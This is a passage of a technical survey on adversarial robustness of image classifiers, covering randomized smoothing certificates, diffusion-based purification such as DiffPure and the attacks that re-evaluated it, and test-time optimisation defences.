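This method combines preprocessing with repeated prediction. Carlini and colleagues retrained neither model and certified 71.1% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5, 14 percentage points above the previous best result. Accuracy without an attack was 82.8%, compared with 88.6% for the classifier alone.

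"For free" doesn't count the computation needed to train the two large models, and the classifier also used extra training data. On CIFAR-10, the method reached 63.0% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 with a classifier pretrained on a larger dataset, but 55.7% with one trained on CIFAR-10 alone. A little fine-tuning on denoised images made up for the missing data, raising the second classifier's certified accuracy to 63.8%.

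A diffusion model normally works in hundreds of small steps and adds fresh noise after each one. When Carlini and colleagues used all these steps on very noisy pictures, the model produced sharp details that sometimes belonged to another class. A single step gave blurrier but more faithful pictures, which the classifier classified correctly more often. A multi-step method without the fresh noise did better than the single step. At $\sigma = 1$, it raised one classifier's accuracy on denoised pictures from 35.8% to 53.8%, but it ran the diffusion model 35 times per copy.

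In *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues (2025) certify the robustness of a long denoising process that the input guides throughout. They treat each step as revealing noisy information about the input, and they bound the total information revealed.

### Certified accuracy on ImageNet

Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test pictures that a model classifies correctly with a certificate of at least that radius. The leading results of 2025 come from changing the classifier or the noise.

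*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes the classifier on the denoiser's errors. It adjusts the noise added to each training picture in the direction that raises the classifier's loss after denoising, much as PGD adjusts an image. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (Lei, Berner and colleagues, 2025) trains one network to represent noisy and clean versions of a picture alike, so the network needs no separate denoiser.

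*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) chooses $\sigma$ separately for each picture. An attacker could then try to change the choice of $\sigma$ as well as the class, so the method uses a second smoothed classifier to choose $\sigma$, certifies that choice too, and reports the smaller of the two radii. The paper's proofs have a computer-checked version in the language Lean.

| | No attack | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 3.0 |
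|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 67% | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |
| *Denoised Smoothing* | 60% | 33% | 14% | – | – |
| Carlini and colleagues | 82.8% | 71.1% | 54.3% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| Lei and colleagues | 77.4% | 64.0% | 51.2% | 32.6% | – |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 79% | 74% | 64% | 40% | 29% |
| Sun and colleagues, $\sigma$ chosen per picture | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 17.0% | – |

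Except in the last row, the figures at different radii may come from different noise levels, so no single model has all of them.

Hedayatnia and colleagues report the highest figures, but they certified only 100 pictures, which leaves a margin of error of about 9 points at a radius of 0.5. Carlini and colleagues used 1,000 and Lei and colleagues 500. The advantage that Lei and colleagues report depends partly on their having rerun the method of Carlini and colleagues with a smaller classifier, which certified 61.0% at a radius of 0.5 instead of 71.1%. Their gain in speed is clearer. With 10,000 copies, their smaller model certified a picture in 6 seconds, compared with almost 4 minutes for the diffusion model with a classifier and 52 minutes for a method with repeated denoising.

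Choosing $\sigma$ for each picture is a compromise between noise levels. With $\sigma$ fixed at 0.5, Sun and colleagues certified 64.4% of pictures at a radius of 0.5 and 52.4% at 1.0, but none at 2.0. With $\sigma$ at 1, they certified 24.0% at 2.0, but only 47.8% at 0.5 and 37.4% at 1.0. Their method, which chooses $\sigma$ for each picture, scored between the two at all three radii.

In 2026, Lin and colleagues reported higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing, with far less computation and no training on noisy inputs. They replace the noisy passes through the network with votes drawn from a linear approximation of it. Their confidence bound covers the approximated votes, so the certificate also depends on how well the approximation matches the network. Their figures are therefore not comparable with those in the table.

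Papers also report the average certified radius, which can be misleading. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, prove that a trivial classifier can make this average arbitrarily large. For instance, a classifier that always answers "horse" is right only on horses, but no change to a horse image can alter its answer. With enough noisy copies, the certified radii on horses can become large enough to give a high average despite the errors on all other images.

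### A lower bound that needs no attack

A certificate covers every change within the radius, including those no attack has found, so certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy, apart from the small chance of error in step 3. The proof doesn't use gradients, so gradient masking can't inflate the result. Using too few noisy copies can't inflate it either, because that only makes the certified radius smaller.

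Attacks can still serve as a check on the implementation. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) compares accuracy under attack with certified accuracy on network traffic. Under an attack prepared on a substitute model, the smoothed classifier correctly classified between 91.4% and 100% of the samples it had got right before the attack. Certified accuracy was between 59.4% and 81.7%. The gap does not show how cautious the certificates are, because a stronger attack might have narrowed it, and certified accuracy also counts as failures the samples that the classifier got wrong from the start.

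A certificate can also be useful for an image that an attacker may already have changed. If the image has a certified radius of 0.64 and the attacker could have changed it by at most 0.5, the original would have received the same answer. The certificate does not show whether that answer is correct.

### Euclidean radii and pixel budgets

Gaussian noise certifies a Euclidean distance, which poorly matches a limit on the change to each pixel value. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 moves it a Euclidean distance of about 1.74, far beyond the radius of 0.64 in the example. Within that radius, an attacker can change a single value by 163 brightness steps, or every value equally by fewer than 3.

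Certifying a radius of 1.74 at $\sigma = 0.5$ requires the winning class to get about 99.97% of the votes. Sun and colleagues certified 8.8% of CIFAR-10 pictures at a radius of 1.75, whereas the best model on RobustBench has 73.71% robust accuracy at 8/255. We can't tell from these figures which network is more robust, because the first is a lower bound for a larger set of changes and the second is an upper bound from attacks. But they show how little a Euclidean certificate can prove about robustness on the standard benchmark.

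The mismatch is worse for larger pictures. An ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and changing each by 4/255 gives a total change of length 6.1. With $\sigma = 1$ and 100,000 copies, the largest possible certified radius is 3.8. The radius of 0.5 common in ImageNet results covers a change of only a third of a brightness step in every value. Larger pictures do tolerate somewhat more noise before they become unrecognisable. Other noise distributions give certificates for other measures of distance.

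Too much noise can stop a smoothed classifier from ever predicting some classes. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues, 2020) proves that smoothing shrinks decision regions and makes accuracy uneven between classes, and that training with noise does not necessarily prevent this. Suppose the inputs are single numbers, one class covers the interval from −0.5 to 0.5, and another covers everything else. At the centre of the interval, the narrow class gets 68% of the votes with $\sigma = 0.5$ but only 38% with $\sigma = 1$. With $\sigma = 1$, the smoothed classifier therefore never predicts the narrow class, even though the base classifier classifies every input correctly.

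### The sampled vote

The theorem describes a vote over infinitely many noisy copies, but a service can only classify a finite number. In the example with 90% of the votes for "horse", a shift of 0.6, which is within the certified radius, can reduce that share to 53%. The ideal classifier still answers "horse", but with 100 copies and two classes, the wrong class would get more votes about 23% of the time. An attacker who submitted the picture 20 times would almost certainly succeed at least once.

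Cohen and colleagues' prediction procedure guards against this by abstaining unless the winner has a convincing lead. At their usual confidence level, "horse" would need at least 67 of the 100 votes, so the service would abstain more than 99% of the time. An attacker can therefore make the service abstain even within the certified radius. A defender can reduce this problem by using more copies or by certifying a smaller radius within which the winner keeps a clear lead.

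*Randomized Smoothing under Attack* (Maho, Furon and Le Merrer, 2022) tested sampled classifiers against black-box attacks. It found that the settings that gave high certified robustness differed greatly from those that stopped the attacks while preserving accuracy.

The certificate can also be wrong, because the classifier might by chance predict the candidate unusually often on the 100,000 copies. The error rate is at most 0.1% per picture, so a test set of 10,000 would have up to 10 wrong certificates on average.

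### The cost of certification

According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying the 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures with 100,000 noisy copies of each takes more than 1,500 GPU-hours. On CIFAR-10, the diffusion model and classifier of Carlini and colleagues process 825 copies per second on an A100 GPU. At that rate, certifying one picture with 100,000 copies takes two minutes, and the full test set of 10,000 pictures takes 14 days.

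*RRISE* reduces this computation by training another network to predict the vote shares, then calibrating its predictions so that the resulting radii are valid with high probability. This calibration depends on new inputs resembling the calibration data, and an attacker's image may not. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) also proposes certificates that need less computation, but their guarantees hold on average across inputs instead of for each one.

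Some certified defences need no sampling, so their guarantees carry no risk of sampling error. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) build networks whose layers never increase the distance between two inputs. A small change to the picture can then change the scores only slightly, so a safe radius can be calculated after one forward pass from the gap between the highest score and the others. Earlier networks of this kind were small, mostly with at most 32 million parameters, and did poorly on ImageNet. Hu and colleagues trained versions with 1 to 2 billion parameters and improved certified accuracy at a radius of 1 by up to 8% over the earlier networks. The defender has to train a restricted architecture from the start, whereas smoothing can use an existing classifier.

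## Diffusion purification: noising and rebuilding the input

Diffusion purification adds noise to the input once, rebuilds the picture in about a hundred small steps and classifies the result. It uses the same kind of model as the certified defence of Carlini and colleagues, but does not take votes or prove that the prediction is robust.

*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced DiffPure, the best-known version. The paper reported 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of up to 8/255, about 5 percentage points more than the best network of the same architecture adversarially trained without extra data. In later tests, DiffPure's robust accuracy ranged from 17% to 48%, and researchers still disagree about how to measure it.

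### From noisy picture to prediction

DiffPure needs an ordinary classifier and a diffusion model trained on similar pictures, and it changes neither. It handles an input $x_a$, which an attacker may have altered, in three stages:

1. Add noise up to a chosen level $t^*$: $x_{t^*} = \sqrt{\alpha}\,x_a + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\epsilon$.
2. Remove the noise step by step, from $t = t^*$ down to 1:

$$x_{t-1} = \frac{x_t + \beta_t\, s_\theta(x_t, t)}{\sqrt{1-\beta_t}} + \sqrt{\beta_t}\,z_t.$$

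3. Classify the rebuilt picture $x_0$.

Here $\epsilon$ and $z_t$ are fresh Gaussian noise, $\beta_t$ is the small amount of noise for step $t$, and $\alpha$ shrinks as $t^*$ grows. The score model, a network written $s_\theta$, estimates the direction in which a picture at step $t$'s noise level becomes more probable. Each step moves the picture in that direction and then adds a little noise back. DiffPure uses the last 100 of the diffusion model's 1,000 steps on CIFAR-10 and the last 150 on ImageNet.

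GDMP, a related defence, also steers each step towards the input so that the rebuilt picture keeps the input's content. *Random Sampling for Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification* (2024) describes such guidance as the focus of current research on these defences.

Neither model trains on adversarial examples, so the defence is not tied to one kind of attack. Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure against per-pixel changes, changes with an $\ell_2$ limit and slight warping of the picture, and it kept 70.0%, 70.9% and 55.0% accuracy respectively. A network trained only against per-pixel changes kept 49.0%, 19.2% and 4.8%. However, DiffPure's figures depend on a way of computing gradients that later tests found to be weak.

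### Choosing the noise level

Too little noise leaves the attacker's change in place, and too much destroys the picture's content. When Nie and colleagues raised the noise level from 75 steps to 100, clean accuracy fell from 91.0% to 89.0%, while accuracy under a BPDA attack rose from 77.4% to 81.4%. At still higher noise levels, accuracy under attack fell too.

They also proved two theorems about this trade-off. The first is that the distributions of clean and attacked pictures move closer together as noise increases, though they are not necessarily close at the level DiffPure uses. After 100 steps, the noise in each pixel value has a standard deviation of about 43 brightness steps, which easily hides a change of 8. But an attacker who changes all 3,072 values by 8 shifts the whole picture by about ten standard deviations in one direction, so the noisy copies of a single picture with and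 without the attack hardly overlap. The denoising has to remove the change because the noise alone cannot.

The second theorem gives an upper limit on the distance between the rebuilt picture and the clean original: the size of the attacker's change plus two terms that grow with the noise level. The theorem shows why the noise should stay low, but it can't show that purification brings a picture closer to the original, because the limit is never smaller than the attacker's change.

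### Why the first attacks were weak

An attacker with full knowledge wants the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to the original pixels. Ordinary software computes this by storing the internal results of every layer and working backwards. Each denoising step runs a network with tens of layers, so the whole defence is thousands of layers deep (Kang, Song and Li, 2023, *DiffAttack*), and memory use grows with the number of steps. Gradients can also vanish or explode over so many layers, and each run takes a different path because it uses fresh noise.

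Researchers first approximated the gradient, but one such method, BPDA, had little effect on diffusion purification. Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which solves a second equation backwards along the denoising path and so avoids storing the intermediate results. The gradient is exact in theory, but in practice it depends on the accuracy of a numerical solver.

In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) replaced the long denoising path with a shorter one that removes the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps. The attacker can differentiate through this surrogate and then test the image on the real defence. Under PGD with EOT, DiffPure kept 74.38% accuracy against gradients from the adjoint method and 46.84% against gradients from the surrogate. GDMP's accuracy fell from 75.59% under BPDA to 24.06% under the surrogate attack.

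Lee and Kim also found AutoAttack too weak for testing diffusion purification. DiffPure's accuracy was 63.60% under AutoAttack with surrogate gradients, almost 17 points higher than under PGD with EOT. The original 70.64% came from AutoAttack with adjoint gradients.

An attacker who sees only the model's outputs is less successful. When Kang and colleagues ran Square Attack against DiffPure, accuracy fell from 89.02% to 82.81%.

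### Checkpointed gradients

A surrogate gradient belongs to a slightly different purifier. Checkpointing gives the exact gradient of the real one, at the price of doing the denoising twice:

```
for t = t* down to 1:                 # keep no internal results
    draw z[t]; store x[t] and z[t]
    x[t−1] ← step(x[t], z[t])
g ← gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to x[0]
for t = 1 up to t*:
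    recompute step(x[t], z[t]), keeping its internal results
    g ← gradient passed back through this one step to x[t]
    discard the internal results
g ← √α · g                            # back through the first noising
```

By the chain rule, backpropagating through one denoising step at a time gives the same gradient as backpropagating through the whole chain at once. Memory then holds the activations of only one step, along with the stored images, and a hundred CIFAR-10 images take little more than a megabyte.

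In *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, Du, Hill and Cai (2026) measured the memory and computing time needed to backpropagate through an older type of purifier that takes 1,500 steps. Ordinary backpropagation ran out of memory after 150 steps. Checkpointing handled all 1,500 with constant memory and about twice the computing time per step.

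Small programming errors can still ruin the result. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) found several in earlier attacks. In one, the backward pass rounded each step's time value differently from the forward pass. The discrepancies were tiny, but over 100 steps the error grew as large as the gradient.

Attacks on guided purifiers need extra care because the input also affects every denoising step through the guidance. That guidance is often itself a gradient, so the attacker needs second derivatives, which standard software leaves out by default. MimicDiffusion is an extreme case because it generates the image from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance. Without second derivatives, the attacker learns almost nothing about how to change the input. The MimicDiffusion paper reported 92.67% robust accuracy. Kassis and colleagues included these derivatives and measured 25.78%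 by majority vote over 128 draws, and 2.73% when a single wrong draw counted as a success for the attacker.

### From 70.64% to 42.75%

Kang and colleagues designed their attack, DiffAttack, to reduce both the memory and the vanishing gradients. It uses a form of checkpointing and adds a second term to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{dev}}.$$

The first term is the usual classification loss. The second compares the picture at selected noise levels as noise is added with the picture at the same levels as noise is removed, and grows as they differ more. It gives the attack a signal at intermediate steps, where the classifier's gradient may no longer be informative. DiffAttack lowered DiffPure's robust accuracy from 70.64% to 46.88%, about the same as Lee and Kim had measured.

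Kassis and colleagues and Du and colleagues both report that DiffAttack still used the adjoint method against DiffPure and applied checkpointing only to other purifiers. Du and colleagues reran the attack, saved the resulting images and scored them separately. DiffPure classified 55.49% of them correctly with one draw per image and 61.57% when they averaged over 50 draws.

Their own attack, MEFA, uses PGD-type steps with exact gradients, averaged over 20 draws at each of 100 steps. On 510 images, it reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 45.69% with one draw and 42.75% with the average over 50 draws. When they scored the adjoint attack the same way on 100 images, it lowered accuracy only from 93.33% to 91.67%. The surrogate attack reduced accuracy to 50.59% and took about 4 minutes per image, compared with 18 for MEFA.

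The older 1,500-step purifier lost far more accuracy. It comes from *Stochastic Security*, whose lead author, Hill, also co-wrote the MEFA paper. Its accuracy under BPDA was 54.9% in the original evaluation, but a version with smoother activation functions kept 6.08% when attacked with exact gradients.

On ImageNet, with perturbations of up to 4/255, the MEFA attack lowered DiffPure's accuracy to 22% with one classifier and 34% with another. Nie and colleagues had measured 40.93% and 44.39%, respectively. Du and colleagues tested MEFA on only 100 images in this setting.

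### What DiffBreak's theorem proves

Kassis and colleagues argue that purification has a more fundamental problem than weak tests. According to the theorem in *DiffBreak*, a gradient attack "optimizes the entire reverse diffusion process" and modifies the score model's parameters, so the purifier itself produces adversarial pictures. This would contradict the assumption, held by supporters of purification, that denoising returns every picture to the distribution of natural images.

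For the proof, let $M_y$ be the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct class, and let $Q(x)$ be the chance of a wrong answer, averaged over all the noise. $Q$ can be written in two ways:

$$Q(x) = \int \Pr(\text{wrong} \mid x_0)\; p(\text{path} \mid x)\; d\,\text{path} \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{noise}}\big[1 - M_y(x_0)\big].$$

In the first form, the input affects only how probable each denoising path is. Kassis and colleagues conclude from this that the attack acts on the purifier and not on the classifier. In the second form, the noise does not depend on the input, so for smooth networks the gradient can move inside the average:

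$$\nabla_x Q(x) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{noise}}\big[\nabla_x M_y(x_0)\big].$$

An attacker can estimate the right-hand side by averaging exact gradients over many draws, which is what EOT does.

The proof therefore shows that EOT with exact gradients gives the direction that raises the average error fastest. The result holds for any smooth random preprocessing, including noise with no diffusion model. It does not show that the attack will succeed. If a purifier returned the same picture for every input, the equations would still hold, but the gradient would be zero and the attack would have no effect.

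The claim about parameters is a matter of notation. Kassis and colleagues write the score model's weights as a function of the input, but the weights stay fixed throughout the attack. The proof also does not show that the attack targets the purifier instead of the classifier, because both forms describe the same gradient and the second passes through the classifier. The evidence that DiffPure is fragile comes from the experiments.

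Kassis and colleagues also take the theorem to mean that special attack losses are unnecessary. The theorem can't establish that either, since following the direction in which the loss rises fastest at one point need not lead to its maximum. But their tests mostly support the claim. With the same exact gradients and a majority vote over ten draws, plain AutoAttack and DiffAttack both reduced DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 39.45%. On ImageNet, with a vote over eight draws, DiffAttack was weaker, leaving one classifier with 42.21% accuracy, compared with 32.81% under AutoAttack. Against GDMP on CIFAR-10, DiffAttack was stronger by about 2 points.

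### Ten draws, a vote or an average

DiffPure, as Nie and colleagues proposed it, purifies an image once and classifies the result. Because the purification is random, an attacker can submit the same image again, and it may be misclassified on a later draw. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argued in *DiffHammer* that tests with a single draw underestimate this risk. Their attack, also called DiffHammer, focuses on the most vulnerable purification paths instead of averaging over all of them, and their tests account for repeated draws.

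Kassis and colleagues scored attacks the same way. They purified the image ten times at every step of the attack and counted the attack as successful as soon as one purified copy was misclassified. DiffPure's accuracy was 17.19% under this scoring, compared with 39.45% when the attack had to fool the classifier on a majority of the ten copies. They note that services such as spam filters often cannot limit how many times someone tries.

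Du and colleagues object to stopping an attack at the first wrong answer. They treat the defence as a single classifier whose output is the average over all possible draws, and they estimate that average from 50 draws of the finished image. In an attack they examined, the loss at the first wrong answer was much lower than at later steps, which suggests that an unlucky draw caused the error. Single draws also make the results unstable. In three repeated trials on the same 60 images, accuracy ranged from 48.3% to 58.3% with one draw and from 55.0% to 58.3% with 50 draws.

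The table compares results with exact gradients at 8/255. The smaller classifier is WideResNet-28-10, a wide network with 28 layers, and the larger is WideResNet-70-16, which has 70 layers.

| How the attack scores a success | Tested by | Classifier | DiffPure's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One draw of the finished image is wrong | Kassis and colleagues | Smaller | 48.05% |
| One draw of the finished image is wrong | Du and colleagues | Smaller | 45.69% |
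| The average over 50 draws of the finished image is wrong | Du and colleagues | Smaller | 42.75% |
| Any of 20 draws of the finished image is wrong | Kassis and colleagues | Smaller | 30.86% |
| Any of 20 draws of the finished image is wrong | Kassis and colleagues | Larger | 35.16% |
| A vote over 10 draws is wrong at any attack step | Kassis and colleagues | Larger | 39.45% |
| Any of 10 draws is wrong at any attack step | Kassis and colleagues | Larger | 17.19% |

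When both groups test one draw on the smaller classifier, their results differ by 2.4 points, well within the margin of error for tests on 256 and 510 images. The headline figures, 42.75% and 17.19%, differ by about 26 points. Of these, 22 come from changing the scoring rule, with the same classifier and attack, from counting any wrong draw as a failure to taking a majority vote. The choice of classifier probably does not explain the rest, since the larger one did better in the only direct comparison.

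The objection to early stopping is partly valid, even for a service that allows ten attempts. If an image is misclassified on 5% of draws, a tester who makes ten draws at each of 100 attack steps is almost certain to see a misclassification and count the attack as a success. But an attacker who then submits the finished image ten times has only a 40% chance of success. The figure of 17.19% therefore exaggerates what ten submissions of one image would achieve. The result with 20 draws of a finished image, 30.86% on the smaller classifier, is a better estimate of the resubmission risk, although that attack ran for only 20 steps and a longer one might succeed more often.

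An average over 50 draws, by contrast, applies to a service that purifies the input 50 times for every answer, which is a different defence from the original DiffPure and takes more computation. On an A100 GPU, Kassis and colleagues needed 5.3 seconds to purify one CIFAR-10 picture once, 6.5 seconds for ten copies in parallel and 26.5 seconds for 128.

Even with averaging, DiffPure is only about as robust as the network that Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017, although DiffPure's clean accuracy is about 6 points higher. It is far less robust than the best adversarially trained networks, which need only one pass.

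### A change spread over neighbouring pixels

Voting over more draws helps against attacks that stay within 8/255. With 128 draws, DiffPure's accuracy on the larger classifier rose from 39.45% to 47.72%. Kassis and colleagues suggest that such attacks make sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, which the noise easily covers. They therefore designed a low-frequency attack, which produces smoother changes over larger areas.

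The attack adds an unrestricted change to the picture, then passes it through a chain of filters. Each filter replaces a pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. Every pixel has its own weights, whereas an ordinary blur uses the same weights everywhere. The attack adjusts these per-pixel weights and the added change together. Further weights, based on colour, limit mixing across the edges of objects.

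There is no limit on the change to each pixel value. Instead, the attack uses LPIPS, a neural network's estimate of how different two pictures look to a person, and minimises

$$\ell(x_{\text{adv}}, y) + c\,\max\{\text{LPIPS}(x, x_{\text{adv}}) - 0.05,\; 0\}.$$

The loss $\ell$ falls as the classifier becomes more wrong. The second term is zero as long as the visual difference stays below 0.05, a threshold that Kassis and colleagues took from earlier work.

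On CIFAR-10 with a vote over 128 draws, DiffPure kept 2.73% accuracy with the smaller classifier and 3.13% with the larger one, while GDMP kept at most 0.39%. On ImageNet with a vote over eight draws, neither defence kept more than 0.39%.

These results show that voting does not protect DiffPure against every change that is hard to see. It is unclear how much of the damage comes from the smoothness of the changes, because the attack may also change individual pixels by more than 8/255. The evidence that the changes are hard to see comes from the LPIPS threshold and sample pictures, not from a new test with viewers.

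Adversarial training did not help either. Under the same attack, an adversarially trained network classified only 2 of 256 images correctly (0.78%). Kassis and colleagues do not make clear whether DiffPure processed the images before they reached that network. Either way, the network had been trained against a different kind of change.

### Randomness and retrained purifiers

If noise doesn't remove the attacker's change, something else must explain the remaining accuracy. *How Do Diffusion Models Improve* (2025) notes that earlier work had overestimated DiffPure's benefit and that the mechanism was still poorly understood. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* that most of the robustness comes from the random draws.

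They tested this by giving the attacker the exact random numbers the defence would use. A purifier that added noise only at the start and then denoised deterministically lost almost all its robustness when the attacker knew the starting noise. A second purifier, which also added noise during denoising, as DiffPure does, kept much of its robustness when the attacker knew only the starting noise, but lost most of it when the attacker knew all the noise. Lucas and colleagues had seen a milder version of this effect when they reused one noise pattern in a diffusion purifier.

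A real attacker would need the random seed, which a defender can keep secret, so the test is more useful as a diagnosis of the purifier than as a model of a real attack. If the purifier reliably removed adversarial changes, knowing the noise would not help an attacker so much. Liu and colleagues found that the loss rises steeply in a direction that an attacker with the random numbers can find, whereas adversarial training flattens the loss in all directions. Random draws hide that direction, even from an attacker who averages gradients.

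Nie and colleagues had also found randomness important. In their tests, deterministic denoising lowered robust accuracy from 70.64% to 39.86%, but the attack used adjoint gradients. Liu and colleagues compared their two purifiers under PGD with ten draws per gradient, and robust accuracy was 47.27% with noise during denoising and 42.19% without it, a gap of only 5 points. Some of the earlier gap may therefore have come from a weaker attack, although the two studies used different diffusion models.

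Liu and colleagues propose training the diffusion model to remove adversarial changes. Their method searches for changes that still fool a fixed classifier after denoising and reshapes them to resemble Gaussian noise. It then trains the diffusion model to remove these changes, and repeats both steps. They report that this improved robustness across several diffusion methods and datasets. The adversarial diffusion bridge model (ADBM) similarly trains the denoising process to turn a noised adversarial image back into its clean original.

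Retraining the purifier removes some of purification's advantages. The trainer again has to choose in advance which changes to the input to prepare for, and the purifier may come to depend on the classifier used in training.

Even an ordinary purifier needs a diffusion model trained on the kind of picture it has to rebuild. Du and colleagues placed different diffusion models in front of the same CIFAR-10 classifier and measured its accuracy under attack, averaged over 50 draws. Accuracy was 35.48% with a model trained on CIFAR-10, 37.89% with one trained on a broader collection that included CIFAR-10, and 7.65% with one trained on pictures of food.

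## Defences that run an optimisation for each prediction

DiffPure noises and denoises every image in the same way, but other defences solve a small optimisation problem for each input before classifying it, much as an attacker does with PGD. This lets the defender fit the correction to each image, whereas an ordinary trained network applies the same fixed parameters to all of them. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, re-tested nine such defences and found that none significantly improved on good networks that run no optimisation at prediction time. They distinguish two principles, altering the input and adapting the model.

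### Altering the input: Hedge Defense

Wu, Pan and colleagues (2021), in *Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense*, noticed that adversarial examples are themselves fragile. On an adversarially trained network, a little random noise often restores the correct answer. Their method, Hedge Defense, looks for a more effective change than random noise:

1. Add random noise of up to 8/255 to each value of the received image.
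2. Compute the network's loss ten times, as if each of the ten classes in turn were the correct label, and add up the results.
3. Move every pixel value by 4/255 in the direction that raises this total.
4. Pull back any value that is more than 8/255 from the received image.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 twenty times, then classify the result.

The defence attacks all classes at once because it doesn't know which is correct. Adversarial training flattens the loss around the correct class, so Wu and colleagues expected the attack to do more damage to the wrong ones. They also show that for $C$ classes

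$$\sum_{c=1}^{C} L(f(x), c) = C \cdot \mathrm{KL}\big(u, f(x)\big) + \text{constant},$$

where $u$ gives every class the same probability. Raising the total therefore moves the image away from an undecided prediction.

That doesn't necessarily move the image towards the right answer. With only two classes, the total is lowest when both have a probability of 50%, so small uphill steps raise the probability of whichever class is already ahead. A wrong answer can change only if the random start or a large step carries the image across the boundary. With ten classes, the outcome depends on the network.

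In the original tests, Hedge Defense raised a leading network's accuracy under AutoAttack from 66.16% to 72.66%. But these tests used attack images made against the undefended network, so they were grey-box tests.

### Adapting the model: closed-loop control

Closed-loop control, which Chen, Li and Zhang proposed in 2021, leaves the image alone and corrects the network's activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. It assumes that an adversarial change grows from layer to layer and pushes the activations away from their usual pattern. The defender first runs ordinary training images through the network and finds, for each layer, a low-dimensional space that contains most of the variation in its activations. A prediction then goes as follows:

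1. Run the image through the network with an offset of zero added to each layer's output.
2. Measure how far each layer's activations lie from its usual space.
3. Adjust all the offsets by gradient descent to reduce these distances.
4. Repeat a few times, then make the final prediction with the adjusted offsets.

Chen, Li and Zhang reported 50% accuracy at a budget of 2/255 and argued that an attack on the full defence was infeasible, partly because it would have to steer the offsets towards zero. Croce and colleagues point out that the defence can also fail with non-zero offsets. They rebuilt the defence and measured 34.5% accuracy on attack images generated against the undefended network. They then let the defence choose its offsets, held them fixed and computed the gradient of the final pass. Twenty steps of PGD with this gradient reduced accuracy to 9.5%, and a stronger version of PGD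 reduced it to 5.6%.

### What the static model achieves alone

The table shows seven of the nine defences on CIFAR-10. The static model is the same network without the optimisation loop. The perturbation budget is 8/255 for every defence except closed-loop control.

| Defence | What it adjusts | Reported | Re-measured | Static model | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purifier by Yoon and colleagues | Input | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176 times |
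| Purifier by Shi and colleagues | Input | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518 times |
| Hedge Defense | Input | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46 times |
| AID-Purifier | Input | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40 times |
| Anti-adversaries | Input | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8 times |
| Closed-loop control, 2/255 | Activations | 50% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 59 times |
| SODEF | Activations | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2 times |

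The static column shows that the network behind Hedge Defense is already 63.0% robust on its own, and it runs 46 times as fast without the defence. The network behind the purifier by Yoon and colleagues has no robustness, so the purifier's 33.7% comes entirely from purification. Without the static column, Hedge Defense would look like one of the best of these defences and the purifier like one of the weaker ones. To justify its extra computation, a defence that wraps an existing network has to be more robust than that network under an equally serious attack.

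Five of the nine defences used an adversarially trained network, and none of them made it more robust. Anti-adversaries made no difference, and the other four lowered robust accuracy: AID-Purifier by 5.5 percentage points, Hedge Defense by 2.0, SODEF by 1.7 and a method by Mao and colleagues by 1.0. The evidence that these defences don't help is much stronger than the evidence that they do harm, because three of the four drops were two points or less on about 1,000 images, and Hedge Defense made almost no difference with two other networks.

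An optimisation loop can cause errors because it changes every image, including those the network would have classified correctly. An attacker who knows how the loop works can search for images that it pushes across the decision boundary.

The comparison is less informative when the static model is poor. On SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, AID-Purifier raised a network's robust accuracy from 10.5% to 29.1%. A longer attack reduced that to 25.0%. Croce and colleagues note that standard adversarial training gives more than 40% on this dataset without a purifier.

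### A different attack for each defence

No single attack worked best against all nine defences. SODEF passes the network's features through a numerical solver for a differential equation. Croce and colleagues avoided the solver by making adversarial examples on the static network and submitting them to the full defence. SODEF's original evaluation had also tried this, but it used AutoAttack, which by default returns the original image when it can't fool the static network. Since that network was 53.9% robust, more than half of the images submitted to the full defence were unaltered.

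SODEF scored 60.9% on those images. Its accuracy fell to 52.2% when the attack instead supplied the altered image with the highest loss, whether or not that image had fooled the static network. The RobustBench model mentioned earlier, which lost about 7 points in a similar test, is a larger version of SODEF.

The purifier by Shi and colleagues changes the image so that the network gives similar predictions for two differently transformed copies. It takes five steps at each of eleven strengths and keeps the result with the lowest loss. Ordinary BPDA would treat this whole process as the identity and use only the gradient at the final image. The attack had to cover the intermediate images too, so Croce and colleagues averaged the gradients over all the images to move each one towards a wrong answer. After 1,000 rounds, accuracy was 3.7%, whereas Shi and colleagues had measured 51.02% with one-step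 attacks on the static network.

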